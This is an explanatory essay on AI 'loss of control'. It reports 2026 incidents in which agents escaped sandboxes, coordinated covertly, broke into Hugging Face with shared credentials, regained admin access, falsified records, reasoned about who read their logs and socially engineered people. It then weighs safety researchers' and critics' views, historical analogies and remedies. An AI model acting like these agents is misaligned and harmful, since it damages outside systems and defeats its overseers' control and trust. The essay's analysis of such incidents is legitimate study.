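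The sensing part of the control loop worked better than the deciding part. Monitoring tools raised alarms, but the people who received them treated each one as a separate security problem. OpenAI says incident-response leaders did not understand in early July that agents were communicating or why it mattered. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes the alarms as signals the company missed or failed to act on. The stuck valve at Davis-Besse, about eighteen months before Three Mile Island, was a similar missed chance.

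The early July repair also closed one route without removing the agents' tendency to look for one. Some of the agents that built the second message board ran on a model that had been trained while the first was in use. They found a new method because OpenAI had blocked the one they knew.

OpenAI did not end the attack on Hugging Face either. Many of the agents, including those coordinating the others, stopped at the same moment early on 12 July. METR does not know why, but thinks an outside process probably ended them. Hugging Face removed the rest. OpenAI decided to stop the tests twelve days after the agents first accessed the internet in this episode.

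Once OpenAI made that decision, it was able to end the tests within about a day of the alarm, though it found and shut down one more version of the research model on 29 July. Cleaning up was harder. On 19 July, agents running on a different internal model came across digital keys that earlier agents had left behind and used them to regain administrator access to the software service. OpenAI had to rebuild part of its research infrastructure. It reported no effect on customers' data or on its products.

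### Other incidents of 2026

Anthropic disclosed four incidents between July and September, according to Hindustan Times. Each began with a model taking part in a hacking test that somebody had accidentally connected to the real internet.

- An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 entered an outside system and read a user's personal information, after trying and failing to abort.
- Claude Opus 4.7 mistook a real business for its fictional target because the names were similar, then downloaded user data and deleted records.
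- An internal research model broke into unrelated accounts before it backed off.
- Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package, which real systems installed.

Anadolu Agency reported in July that the package ran on 15 systems and that some of the tests dated back to April, so the public did not hear of them for months. The missing safeguard was the barrier around the test. At least in the case of the business mistaken for the target, the model was attacking what it had apparently identified as its assigned target, and its developers were wrong about where it was.

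In August the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, reported 19 actions in which agents tried to get results through social engineering, or manipulating people instead of breaking software. Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions and GPT-5.6 Sol took two. The totals alone do not show that Mythos 5 is more prone to social engineering, because they also depend on how often the institute ran each model and on what tasks. The same newspaper notes an earlier case from December 2025, when researchers at the Chinese company Alibaba found that an agent they were training, called ROME, was trying to mine cryptocurrency. If nobody had asked for the money, this is an example of an agent trying to acquire resources for no assigned purpose.

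OpenAI had another escape on 20 September, after strengthening its security, when an agent got out of its sandbox during a training run and contacted an outside chatbot. In a lawsuit against OpenAI on 16 November, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, alleged that the company detected the behaviour within minutes, but that nothing stopped the run automatically and it continued for two more hours until people intervened. No court has tested the allegation.

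On 18 November OpenAI disclosed an incident from a few weeks earlier that caused no harm. After losing its working memory in a reset, an agent wrote programs that would have secretly copied outgoing email to an unauthorised recipient, but it never ran them. OpenAI suspects, but is not sure, that this was caused by training meant to help models resist malicious instructions hidden in the material they read. If that is correct, a safety measure led to the unsafe behaviour, much as a relief valve contributed to the accident at Three Mile Island.

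Counts of such incidents vary widely. METR had documented 44 across the major developers, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. California says OpenAI told investigators about more than 80 of its own cases but had made only 27 public. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British research organisation, counted 11.3 reported incidents a day in the 30 days to 7 August, or about 340, compared with an earlier peak of 10.5 a day in March. Reports increase with publicity and with the number of agents in use, so the rise doesn't show that agents became harder to control. More cases will probably emerge, since OpenAI was notifying more than 100 organisations about its agents' activity in October, according to Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI Alerts More Than 100 Groups About Rogue AI Agent Activity* (2026).

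### Loss of control, or badly designed tests?

Stuart Russell told a conference in India in November 2026 that "we are already seeing significant loss of control events happening." He cited the events of July, saying that OpenAI's agents had escaped, broken into Hugging Face, and then come back and taken control of a large part of OpenAI. He added that the same thing could easily happen in financial markets.

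According to OpenAI, agents gained administrator control over parts of its research infrastructure, but the company does not describe them controlling a large part of OpenAI. The agents that regained access on 19 July ran on a different model in a separate test, and they used what the earlier agents had left behind. It is therefore misleading to say that the escaped agents returned.

Others could reasonably call the July incident a failure of test design. OpenAI told its agents to hack, removed the filters, set tasks that nobody could complete and let supposedly isolated agents share a service. Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's account, told Fortune (2026) that the agent "wasn't trying to break things" and had behaved somewhat cautiously. OpenAI later found that the instructions it gives its public products made agents more than 100 times less likely to break into systems outside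 their task, and that its automatic reviewer would have flagged most of the dangerous actions. These findings come from the company's own preliminary experiments, and it has an interest in showing that its products are safe.

A hundredfold reduction might not have been enough either. Applied evenly, it would have cut the number of attackers from 700 to about seven. But a single agent found the credentials and gave them to the others, so the danger did not depend on hundreds of agents having the idea independently.

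The instructions also count against this explanation, because they limited the agents to the specified weakness. METR found that agents recognised the attack as out of scope and unethical but joined in anyway. Among 533 agents that had been on the message board for some hours before the attack, more than 90% took part. Only a small minority of the agents OpenAI had launched used the board, which suggests that both the tasks and the other agents' requests mattered.

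Similar behaviour had appeared in tasks unrelated to hacking. In May, an agent completing a spreadsheet could not open some linked files, so it tried to break through the software service to reach the internet. Another agent, which had to make a social media post show a certain time, gave itself administrator rights because the website had no such setting. OpenAI's training rewarded some successes of this kind, and the company found that agents increasingly probed their surroundings over one training run. A better test would have prevented the break-in at Hugging Face but would not have removed what the model had learned.

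The two explanations are compatible. A company that designs a test badly, misreads its alarms and cannot account for its agents for twelve days has lost control of them, even if its own decisions were the only cause. Whether that loss of control is "significant" depends on the definition, as it does for the other incidents.

| Incident | EU Code's wording | 2026 Safety Report | Degree in Stix and colleagues' scale |
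|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI and Hugging Face, July | Yes, because OpenAI could not reliably direct its agents | No, because it regained control without extreme cost | Deviation, unless the damage exceeded about $1.4 billion |
| Anthropic's misconnected tests | Arguable, since some models may have been following instructions | No | Deviation |
| Social engineering in British tests | Arguable, since the testers may still have been able to stop the agents | No | Deviation at most |
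| OpenAI's escape of 20 September | Yes, for about two hours, if the lawsuit is accurate | No | Deviation |
| Email programs, disclosed 18 November | Doubtful, because the agent never ran them | No | None, since no harm followed |

The scientific panel on AI that reported to the United Nations in September 2026 uses a definition close to the EU's, in which people cannot reliably direct, constrain or stop an autonomous system. The July incident also fits this definition. None of the incidents counts as a loss of control under California's SB 53, because nobody died or was hurt. The falsified records of July might still fall under the law's separate rule on models that deceive their developers. ExploitGym tested hacking and was not meant to provoke deception, but lawyers could disagree about whether such small forgeries showed a materially higher risk of catastrophe.

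The July incident also provides some of the evidence that Uuk and colleagues found missing. The agents cheated extensively on real computers, and no experimenter had written a script in which cheating was the only option. The evidence of reward hacking and deception is therefore stronger than it was in mid-2025. The agents also reasoned in detail about who would read their logs, which is hard to reconcile with the verdict that situational awareness is implausible, at least for newer models. There is less new evidence of self-preservation. In the August accounts, the agents worked hard to pass a test and get around barriers, but they did not resist being shut down, which nobody was trying to do for most of that time.

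Researchers quoted in Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) doubt that stronger barriers alone will prevent similar incidents as agents improve. The 20 September escape from a system OpenAI had just strengthened gives their view some support. OpenAI's plan includes better sandboxes, changes to training and closer monitoring of agents' reasoning. Monitoring will help only if an alarm stops the agents or reaches someone who will stop them.

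## Do AI safety researchers and technology critics share one concern?

AI safety researchers and technology critics can both call the episode with OpenAI's agents a loss of control, but they mean different things by it. If OpenAI's alarms had stopped the agents early in July 2026, the researchers would have had much less to worry about. Many critics would still have asked why a private company was training such agents and who had agreed to it.

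| | AI safety researchers | Technology critics |
|---|---|---|
| What is out of control? | An AI system, or many of them together | The direction of technology, and how people live with it |
| Does it have aims? | Yes, in the sense that it chooses actions to bring about a result | No, though the companies that build it do |
| When does the loss happen? | Mostly in the future, with smaller cases already | Now, and for a long time past |
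| Who loses? | Developers and operators first, then perhaps everybody | Everybody, for Ellul; workers, users and voters, for many others |
| What counts as evidence? | Experiments, incidents, mathematical models | The history of earlier technologies, and studies of who gains and who is harmed |
| What should people do? | Build systems that accept correction, monitor them, slow development | Regulate companies, give the public a say, do without some technologies |

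These are typical views, and some people hold a mixture. Gradual disempowerment, for example, is an idea from AI safety researchers, but it fits the right-hand column better in most rows.

The fear of losing control over a technology is different from the fear of what it will do when it works as intended. Zimmerman (2026), a venture investor writing in *Palladium* magazine, traces fear of AI back to ancient myths and legends, and his examples include both fears. One is the golem, a clay servant that stopped obeying its maker and escaped. Another is a Roman story about a man who invented flexible glass. The glass worked perfectly, but the emperor Tiberius killed him for fear that it would put glassmakers out of work.

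### Heystee's three mistakes

Heystee makes a more careful attempt to connect the two warnings. Heystee defines something as out of control if it behaves contrary to human interests or purposes and there is no obvious way to bring it back in line with them. The 2025 International AI Safety Report's definition includes a similar condition, that there is no clear path to regaining control. However, Heystee's definition is applied to a whole society organised around efficiency. Heystee avoids calling such a society "rogue" because a rogue machine would oppose people, whereas most people in a technological society cooperate willingly. Their schools and employers have taught them to want what efficient methods can provide.

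Heystee then argues that Bostrom and the Center for AI Safety (CAIS), an American non-profit, misunderstand the danger in three ways.

The description of AI safety researchers as looking for one identifiable machine is fair to Bostrom but less fair to CAIS. Bostrom discusses how to confine a superintelligence, which makes sense only if there is some definite thing to confine, even if it runs on a large network, whereas nobody can confine or reprogram a society's habit of choosing the most efficient method. But Heystee acknowledges that CAIS expects competition to drive AI development at the expense of safety. Christiano and Kulveit have also described losses of control that involve no single machine, and even the active loss of control in July 2026 involved about 700 agents.

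They also assume that people can steer development. Heystee doubts that developers can choose the good parts of a technology and leave out the bad, and borrows an example from Ellul, who thought that nuclear power could not have come without the bomb. History does not support this example very well. Enrico Fermi's team ran the first reactor in Chicago in December 1942, more than two years before anyone tested a bomb, and Canada and Japan later built nuclear power stations without building bombs. The American government did pay for Fermi's reactor because it wanted a weapon, but that shows only that the bomb project sped up reactor research, not that nuclear power was technically impossible without the bomb.

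Heystee's claim that the forces driving AI development ignore calls for a pause is better supported. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with extreme risks, asked AI companies to stop training more powerful systems for six months. The Straits Times' *Are we losing control of AI?* notes that they carried on. Many safety researchers now agree that a company has little power to slow down alone, so they ask for rules that bind its competitors too. Heystee expects such efforts to have a marginal effect at best. The Austrian vote against a finished reactor shows that a society can sometimes do more, though AI companies have far more customers and money behind them than that reactor had.

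Some safety researchers no longer make the last mistake, which is to place the loss in the future. Russell says that significant losses of control are already happening, and Chin and colleagues argue that they have been possible for a long time. For most safety researchers, an AI system that people cannot switch off or correct by any means is still in the future. Heystee agreed in 2023 that no machine had yet defied people in a significant way. The claim that control is already being lost and the claim that the loss lies in the future therefore concern different losses, and both could be true.

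But Heystee's own claim about the present is too strong. California dropped its measure of traffic delay, and Stockholm's voters kept a charge on driving after living with and without it. In both cases, people made part of a technological system serve purposes they had chosen again, though under Heystee's definition they have no obvious way to do so. To defend the claim, Heystee would have to argue that such cases never give people control over the whole system.

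Heystee is willing to accept the experts' judgement that a rogue AI could threaten humanity, and objects only that warnings about the future may convince people that they are in control today.

### Whose values should a machine learn?

Heystee raises a further difficulty, which matters more to safety research than the three mistakes do. Bostrom wants developers to give AI human values, which assumes that people chose their present values freely. Suppose an AI assistant learns from a commuter's behaviour that she wants wider roads. If she wants them only because the shops have moved to the ring road, an assistant that does what she wants will help preserve an arrangement she never chose. Winner calls this adjustment of people's wants to their technology "reverse adaptation", and a perfectly aligned machine could make it harder to undo.

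In 2004 Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the first full-time AI safety researchers, proposed that a powerful AI should act on what people would want if they knew more and had thought for longer. This answers Heystee in principle, but nobody has a reliable way to work out what that would be. Heystee could also reply that engineers would choose the method, and would probably choose one they could measure. Until someone solves this, a safety researcher can succeed completely at alignment without resolving the critic's complaint.

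### Three versions of the control problem

The critics do not all have the same complaint either. In *The Varieties Of The Technological Control Problem* (2019), Adam Elkus distinguishes three conceptions of control.

The designer's conception is Wiener's, in which someone gives her machine an instruction and gets a result she did not want.

In the affected public's conception, a machine may do exactly what its designer intended and still fail the people who live with it. Elkus illustrates this with the low bridges over the roads to Long Island's beaches. Robert Caro's 1974 biography of the New York planner Robert Moses claimed that Moses had them built low to keep out buses and the poor and Black passengers who rode them. Winner had helped make the story famous. Later research discredited the claim, though not the evidence of Moses's prejudice. A design can exclude people without anyone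 intending it, and Elkus concludes that critics who trace a bad result to its origin can easily blame the wrong cause.

Elkus considers Winner's conception the bleakest. In it, people adopt a technology to improve their lives, come to depend on it and can no longer imagine doing without it. Elkus compares this to an abusive relationship, in which the terms change gradually while the victim becomes less able to leave. A mild example is software whose users work around a bug for so long that they forget it was a mistake.

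In Elkus's more serious, military example, armed forces buy computer networks so that small units can act independently, but generals then use the video links to command corporals. As fighting speeds up, analysts tell their superiors that people are too slow and that machines must make more of the decisions. The generals give machines this power on their own, though an observer might suspect that a hostile AI, like Skynet in the *Terminator* films, was manipulating them.

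Machines plotting to take control and people gradually giving it up could look much alike from outside. The difference would show when people tried to reverse course. If rival countries agreed that only humans would decide when to fire, and could check that the others complied, much of the pressure on generals to hand those decisions to machines would disappear. But an AI system with aims of its own might work against the agreement or hide violations of it. Waiting until then to find out could be dangerous, which is a reason to look for hidden aims beforehand, as safety researchers do.

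Most safety researchers start from the designer's conception. Ellul, Kingsnorth and Heystee hold conceptions close to Winner's, and Kulveit's account of gradual disempowerment is also close to it. The critics who focus on the affected public are the least willing to share a cause with safety researchers.

### Critics who reject the comparison

Hanna and Bender argue in Scientific American's *AI Causes Real Harm. Let's Focus on That over the End-of-Humanity Hype* that talk of extinction directs regulators towards imaginary dangers and lets companies make weak voluntary promises. They point instead to wrongful arrests, faked pornography, wage theft by automated management programs, and discrimination in housing and health care. According to a net.wars review, *The AI Con* (2025), their book of the same name treats people who expect AI to destroy the world and people who expect it to save the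 world as two sides of the same coin, because both ignore present harms. They were still critical in May 2026, when the notes to their podcast episode *Bernie Goes Down the X-Risk Rabbithole* (Bender and Hanna, 2026) described a panel on existential threats held by Senator Bernie Sanders as a stop on his "descent into doomerism".

Timnit Gebru, a computer scientist who founded the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR), and the philosopher Émile Torres trace the goal of artificial general intelligence (AGI), a machine able to do almost any mental task, to a group of movements including transhumanism and longtermism. They trace those movements to twentieth-century eugenics. In their summary on DAIR's *The TESCREAL Bundle* page, they say that people in the movement to build AGI use the language of safety "to evade accountability". Gebru told Time that many people want to imagine a sentient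 machine with no humans involved, which helps hide the poorly paid workers the industry relies on.

Gebru, Bender and two colleagues had already applied this argument to the 2023 call for a pause. In DAIR (2023) they wrote that the race to build larger models was a series of decisions made for profit, not a preordained path. Describing AI as an agent about to escape moves the blame from the company to its product. They wanted companies to disclose how they build their systems and answer for the results, and they wanted artists, gig workers and migrants under automated surveillance to have a say. AlgorithmWatch's *Engaging with Long term AI Risk Narratives* (2025) adds that treating superintelligence as destiny puts it ahead of democratic governance and corporate accountability. It notes that one funder, Open Philanthropy, has directed $336 million to safety research focused on alignment.

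These critics still worry about loss of control. Hanna and Bender say that "delegating authority to automated systems" already causes harms, such as the disempowerment of the poor. This is close to passive loss of control, except that Hanna and Bender identify who loses it. If a program wrongly stops a family's benefits and no official will overrule it, the family has lost control to the office that uses the program.

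The remedies that technology critics propose can overlap with those of safety researchers. Jaiswal (2025), in *The TESCREAL Bundle*, reports that Gebru and Torres want developers to build systems with a well-defined purpose. An engineer can test a program that reads X-rays on the kinds of X-ray it will be used on, but nobody can list the conditions under which a machine meant to do everything should work. A safety researcher could accept this argument without accepting their claims about eugenics. Bengio, who thinks extinction is a real danger, proposed in 2025 that developers build AI that explains and predicts without pursuing goals.

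### Replies from the safety side

The most direct reply to Bender and Hanna concerns what AI can do. *"The AI Con" Con*, by a blogger who isn't a safety researcher, criticizes their book for describing the systems of 2020. Their comparison of language models to Magic 8 Balls, toys that give random answers to questions, is certainly out of date. Agents have spent days planning how to deceive a grader and found a way into another company's servers, which no such toy could do. Bender and Hanna could still be right that companies exaggerate, and right about who suffers from faulty systems, but they can no longer dismiss AI that acts outside its instructions as fantasy.

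*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi, 2025) tested the claim that talk of extinction distracts people from present harms, using experiments with more than 10,000 people in the United States and Britain. Participants who read headlines about AI catastrophe became more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about bias or misinformation, and present harms remained their greater concern. This is good evidence against distraction among ordinary readers. It is weaker evidence about legislators, who have limited time, or funders, who have limited money.

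Critics also suspect that the warnings are advertising. Bender told the BBC that they are part of a "pattern of unsubstantiated claims of power", according to Tech Policy Lab's *AI companies distracting with fear mongering, faculty associate says*. A company does gain if customers think its product is powerful enough to be dangerous. But that motive cannot explain the warnings of people with nothing to sell, or of Jacob Coxon, who resigned from Anthropic and in September 2026 accused his two former employers of "gambling with our lives". He blames the companies that make the decisions, as the critics think people should.

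The argument about blame is the weakest part of the critics' case against a shared concern. A dog's owner is responsible when it bites someone, even though the dog has inclinations of its own, and those inclinations are why the owner needs a lead. Likewise, a company can be fully responsible for an agent that pursued a goal nobody gave it, and investigators need to know both what the agent was doing and who released it.

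The critics make a better point when they argue that warning about a technology can prompt people to build it. In *Is the AI “Revolution” the Latest Example of Technological Change Driving History?* (Technology and Society, 2026), the historian G. Pascal Zachary recalls Albert Einstein's August 1939 letter to President Roosevelt about the possibility of an atomic bomb. The letter helped start the American effort to build a bomb before Germany did, although Germany never made a sustained effort to build one. Einstein came to regret signing it. Similarly, the founders of both OpenAI and Anthropic cited the danger of AI as a reason to build it themselves. Developers who consider themselves responsible have a reason to hurry if they are warned that only a responsible developer can prevent disaster.

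### Did people ever have control?

In *Are We Losing Control?*, Edward Lee (2021), an engineer with 40 years of experience in software, rejects the assumption common to both groups that people have control to lose. He calls the belief that technology results from deliberate design "digital creationism". He came to think that technology evolves, and that engineers mainly supply the mutations. He quotes the French philosopher Alain on the fishing boats of Brittany. Builders copied boats that came home and could not copy those that sank, so in a sense the sea designed the boats. Lee suggests that, in the same way, teenagers may have shaped Facebook more than its programmers did.

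Lee also asks who "we" are. He argues that nearly eight billion people cannot jointly steer anything, and that control by Silicon Valley or Wall Street would not reassure everyone else. He concludes that people never had control, so they cannot lose it. They can only nudge technology through incentives, penalties and education. He expects outright bans to fail, and thinks breaking up monopolies could make things worse by speeding up the mutations.

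Lee's account of how software develops is convincing, and it usefully corrects the view that every bad result comes from a bad decision. But his conclusion depends on a strict definition of control, close to designing the whole outcome. His final image is a supertanker that responds to gentle nudges. If the nudges reliably bring it into port, its pilot controls it in the ordinary sense.

Societies have sometimes succeeded in controlling technologies. In the Montreal Protocol of 1987, governments agreed to limit the chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer, and they have since used bans and incentives to end nearly all production of them. The small number of companies making most of the chemicals and the arrival of substitutes helped. Control therefore varies from one technology to another, and people can lose control they once had.

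### Changing a technology before knowing its effects

The Montreal Protocol came after decades of CFC use, once scientists had found the damage to the ozone layer. Acting earlier would have been cheaper, but nobody then knew of a reason to. This fits the Collingridge dilemma, which is that people can change a technology most easily before they know its effects. Collingridge's example was a British royal commission in the early 1900s, which thought the most serious problem with cars was the dust they threw up from untarred roads.

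Better forecasting would help, but Collingridge did not expect it to improve enough, so he advised people to keep their decisions "corrigible", or easy to correct. Soares and his colleagues used the same word to describe machines 35 years later.

A hypothetical council shows what this advice is worth. It can adopt an AI system for deciding benefit claims. There is a 20% chance that the system is harmful, and nobody will know for five years. A sound system would save $15 million. A harmful one would have to go, and removing it in year five would cost $40 million because the staff who knew how to do the work would have left. For $3 million, the council could keep some trained staff and the old procedures, which would reduce the cost of removal to $5 million. Leaving aside harm done in the first five years, the expected values are:

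- refusing the system: 0
- adopting it with no way back prepared: 0.8 × 15 − 0.2 × 40 = $4 million
- adopting it and paying to keep the way back open: 0.8 × 15 − 0.2 × 5 − 3 = $8 million

Preparing a way back is the best choice here. It raises the chance of harm above which the council should refuse the system from about 27% to 60%. But a council under pressure to cut this year's budget will be tempted to skip it and save the $3 million. The careful firm faced the same obstacle with its reviewers.

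Critics and safety researchers can both use this argument, but it is limited in the case safety researchers fear most, where a system prevents its own removal. The council can learn from its mistake because people can still remove a harmful system. If they could not, trained staff and old procedures might be no use, and the council could not wait five years to find out. Safety researchers therefore want proof before release, whereas Collingridge's method, like Winner's epistemological Luddism, depends on trying things and being able to reverse them.

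### What each remedy would achieve

The main proposals fall into four kinds, and each does more for one concern than for the other.

| Remedy | If an AI system resists correction | If people depend on a technology they never chose |
|---|---|---|
| Technical safeguards | Addresses the problem directly | Does little, and may encourage more dependence |
| Slower development | Gives researchers time to find safeguards | Gives the public time to decide, if somebody asks them |
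| Public participation | Lets people forbid a project, but cannot make a machine obey | Addresses the problem directly |
| Refusal | Works only if every capable developer refuses | Works best when a whole community joins in |

Two American bills show how much these remedies can differ, even when their sponsors share a sense of alarm. The Straits Times describes one by Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran that takes a designer's approach. It would require developers to keep the technical ability to turn off advanced AI, and would let the Secretary of Homeland Security order a shutdown. The other, by Senator Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, would pause advanced development until a federal regulator had set safety limits, and would permanently ban systems that surpass human intelligence.

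Anthropic's Amodei proposed a milder approach in September 2026. Development would continue until models came close to dangerous abilities, and companies would then slow or stop until they had effective safeguards. Outside evaluators with employee-like access would check on the companies. The public has no obvious role in this plan except through governments, so the critics' question about who decides would remain largely unresolved.

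Refusal is the oldest of the four. According to *Past Visions of Artificial Futures* (2018), the novelist Samuel Butler and the scientist J. D. Bernal both thought people could probably stop machines from evolving beyond them only by giving up technological development altogether. In 1863 Butler had already suggested that it was too late. Few critics now go so far. Bender and Hanna want people to refuse particular products, which a school or a union can do without waiting for anyone else. This would not stop a laboratory from training a dangerous model, because its investors can wait longer for customers than most companies can.

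### Who signs what

Signatures on public appeals may help show whether the two groups share a concern, but they need to be treated with some care. Schneier on Security (2023) recommends working out who is speaking in order to understand where groups differ over AI. However, PC Gamer's *That Musk-signed open letter calling for a pause on AI development* reports that several names on the 2023 letter were fake, including that of the Chinese president, Xi Jinping.

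One person can hold both concerns, as Bill Joy, a co-founder of the computer company Sun Microsystems, did in "Why the Future Doesn't Need Us", which *Wired* published in April 2000. He had been struck by a passage about a future in which people depend on machines so completely that turning them off "would amount to suicide". He then learned that its author was Theodore Kaczynski, the "Unabomber", who had killed three people and had drawn heavily on Ellul. Joy was appalled by Kaczynski but thought the argument deserved an answer. As an engineer, he also feared that robots, engineered organisms and microscopic machines, unlike bombs, might copy themselves, so that a single mistake could spread. His remedy for both dangers was "relinquishment", an agreement to stop pursuing some kinds of knowledge, as countries had given up biological weapons.

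Research in all three fields continued. John Seely Brown and Paul Duguid replied to Joy the same year, arguing that he had described the technologies in detail but left out how societies respond to them. Jedlička now makes a similar objection to accounts of gradual disempowerment.

The 2023 letter brought the two groups into open conflict, although they agreed on part of it. Its signatories asked whether people should "risk loss of control of our civilization" and said that unelected technology leaders should not make such decisions. Gebru, Bender and their colleagues agreed with the second point in their reply, but they rejected the letter, objecting to its picture of powerful digital minds and its suggestion that society must adapt to whatever AI brings.

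The Future of Life Institute sought broader support with the Statement on Superintelligence of October 2025. Signatories called for a ban on developing superintelligence until there was "broad scientific consensus that it will be done safely and controllably" and "strong public buy-in". Early supporters included the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, Donald Trump's former strategist Steve Bannon, Barack Obama's former national security adviser Susan Rice, and Prince Harry. They probably had different reasons for signing, and the preamble accommodated this by listing concerns that ranged from economic obsolescence and lost dignity to human extinction.

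In late July 2026, after the attack on Hugging Face, more than 1,000 employees of the major AI companies signed a petition for a mechanism to slow AI development. Many probably signed for the safety researchers' reasons, since Coxon and others who warn of extinction come from the same companies. But the petition also supports the critics' account of how people lose control of technology. If the people who build a technology want to slow down but need an outside mechanism to do it, competition is driving them to work faster than any of them would choose to alone.

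Shared demands are therefore weak evidence of a shared concern. If there were convincing proof that people could always correct and stop a superintelligent system, a safety researcher who had signed the 2025 statement only out of fear of losing control could support lifting the ban. A critic could still oppose lifting it because the public had not agreed or because a few companies would own the system. Such proof would also divide supporters of the Sanders–Casar bill, since its permanent ban would still apply to a machine that everyone knew how to switch off.

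## Does "loss of control" describe what is specific to advanced AI?

As the Sanders–Casar ban suggests, "loss of control" leaves out some of what worries people about AI. The term also covers much that has nothing to do with AI. Stix and colleagues found official documents that use it for a swerving car or an infection that spreads unchecked.

Even writers on AI use "loss of control" very broadly. In the Institute for Security and Technology's *Q&A* (2026), one of the researchers behind its report describes loss of control in 2026 as a gradual erosion of human oversight, and includes behaviour in commercial products that people often dismiss as "glitches". Ordinary software has glitches too, so the phrase alone doesn't explain why anyone should worry more about an AI agent than about a payroll program.

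### Five features, and four older things that have some of them

Researchers give more specific reasons for expecting advanced AI to be hard to control. It could adapt to its controller's moves, behave differently during tests, copy itself, act faster than people can respond, and work across many fields. Each of these features also appears in older things.

| Feature | Nuclear reactor | Pathogen | Financial market | Corporation |
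|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adapts to its controller's moves | No | Yes, by natural selection | Yes, through its traders | Yes, through its staff |
| Behaves differently when tested | No | Occasionally, by natural selection | Partly, when banks tidy their accounts before reporting dates | Yes, if its staff cheat |
| Copies itself | No | Yes | No | Slowly, by opening branches and hiring |
| Acts faster than people can respond | Yes | Not in one patient, but an epidemic can outpace a government | Yes | Rarely, except through its machines |
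| Works across many fields | No | No | It prices many things, but only by trading | Yes |

A nuclear reactor resembles advanced AI only in how quickly control can be lost. In January 1961, the power of a small army reactor in Idaho surged within a few thousandths of a second, and the accident killed its three operators. But a reactor can't devise a way around its control rods, so engineers who understand the physics can design for the worst it will do.

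Pathogens can get round the measures people take against them. In 2006 Swedish researchers discovered a strain of chlamydia that lacked the DNA sequence that two widely used tests detected. Patients who carried it tested negative and went untreated, so it spread in the counties that relied on those tests. This required no planning by the bacteria. Natural selection can favour a strain that escapes tests already in use, but it cannot prepare a strain for tests that doctors have not yet introduced.

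Traders and managers can prepare for the rules and tests they face. American law once capped the interest that banks could pay on deposits, and in the early 1970s financiers began offering money-market funds, which the cap did not cover. Volkswagen went further and fitted about 11 million cars with software that recognised official emissions tests and cut pollution fully only during them. Researchers in West Virginia exposed the difference by measuring exhaust on ordinary roads.

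A corporation is the closest of the four to an advanced AI system, since it can plan, deceive an inspector and work in almost any field. However, it acts through people, whom courts can punish. American courts sent a Volkswagen engineer and a manager to prison, which could deter other managers. Employees can also refuse an order or report it. An AI agent has no career or liberty to lose, so such punishment may not deter it. In other respects, an AI agent is easier to control than a corporation. Its developers can run it thousands of times in tests, read its written reasoning and retrain it, which regulators cannot do with a board of directors.

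### Why the combination matters

Software that copies itself at great speed also predates advanced AI. On 25 January 2003, the computer worm Slammer infected about 90% of vulnerable machines within ten minutes, with the number of infections at first doubling every 8.5 seconds. But it depended on one flaw in a Microsoft database program. Network operators blocked its traffic, owners patched the flaw, and the worm had no other way to spread.

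A simple calculation shows what adaptation would add. Suppose a program copies itself and defenders remove each copy they find. Then

new copies per copy = copies made per day × days before removal.

A self-copying program spreads if each copy makes more than one new copy, on average, before defenders find it, and dies out if the average is below one. If each copy makes one more every two days and defenders find it after one day, the average is 0.5. If the program learns to hide for four days, the average rises to 2, and each generation is twice as large as the last. A program that made ten copies a day would spread unless defenders found each copy within 2.4 hours on average. Fast copying gives defenders less time, and adaptation can defeat their detection method.

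A wider range of abilities makes this worse, as Ashby's law would suggest. The Slammer worm could not phone a receptionist and persuade her to reveal a password, but a general AI agent might try that once people had patched the software.

A new kind of system, then, would plan as a company's staff do, copy itself and act at the speed of software, and have no people inside it to deter. Nobody has yet seen a system with all of these traits. The agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 adapted to OpenAI's barriers and reasoned about who might be checking them, but OpenAI had launched those agents itself. Copying is also harder for a large AI model than for Slammer, because the model needs scarce and expensive chips. Uuk and colleagues graded the evidence for self-replication as speculative.

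### Can ordinary means of control be extended to AI?

The Princeton computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor argue in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) against treating AI as something like a separate species. They count electricity and the internet as normal technologies, so by "normal" they do not mean unimportant. Their thesis combines a description of present AI, a prediction about the foreseeable future and a recommendation about how to treat AI, and a reader can accept the description while doubting the prediction.

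Narayanan and Kapoor think people can control AI without locking it away or approving everything it does. AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* quotes their main passage on this. Auditors would assess how well a system meets its stated goals, both before release and periodically afterwards. Monitors would watch it in use so that a person could step in if it behaved unexpectedly. Narayanan and Kapoor also expect dangerous uses to spread slowly enough for people to find faults. They had compiled about 50 uses of software that predicts how individuals will behave, such as who will commit a crime, and found that most still relied on decades-old statistical methods. One reason for such caution is that complex models can fail outside the laboratory. A tool for detecting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, did well in its maker's checks but missed two-thirds of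 cases in hospitals.

*Is AI as normal technology a misnomer?* objects that the essay allows for AI that thinks much as people do, which would not be normal. This is a fair complaint about the title, but it doesn't affect the argument about control. The pair's later *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025) raises a more serious difficulty. It concedes that their worldview can seem almost tautological to people who hold it, as the opposite worldview does to its own supporters. Ellul's theory had a similar problem. But the claim that audits and monitors will keep working as AI improves can be tested against evidence.

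In 2026 they made the thesis more practical by co-writing a paper that proposes measuring an agent's reliability separately from its accuracy (Berkman Klein Center, 2026). The difference matters to anyone who has to control an agent. Suppose an agent succeeds 90% of the time. If it always fails at the same kind of task, its operator can give those tasks to a person. If it fails at random, it has only about a 35% chance (0.9^10) of doing a job correctly ten times in a row, and the operator can't predict which attempt will go wrong.

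In *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate*, the journalist Derek Thompson (2026) asked whether AI is normal. He agreed with Kapoor and Narayanan about its slow effect on jobs, but he thought that risks which surprise even the developers called for extraordinary regulation. Kapoor and Narayanan replied in May 2026 in *AI as Normal Technology*, the newsletter named after their essay. They called a rule extraordinary if it restricts people before anyone has demonstrated harm, burdens companies that are not directly responsible for the harm, or bypasses normal democratic procedure. They argued that the more of these conditions a rule meets, the stronger its justification has to be.

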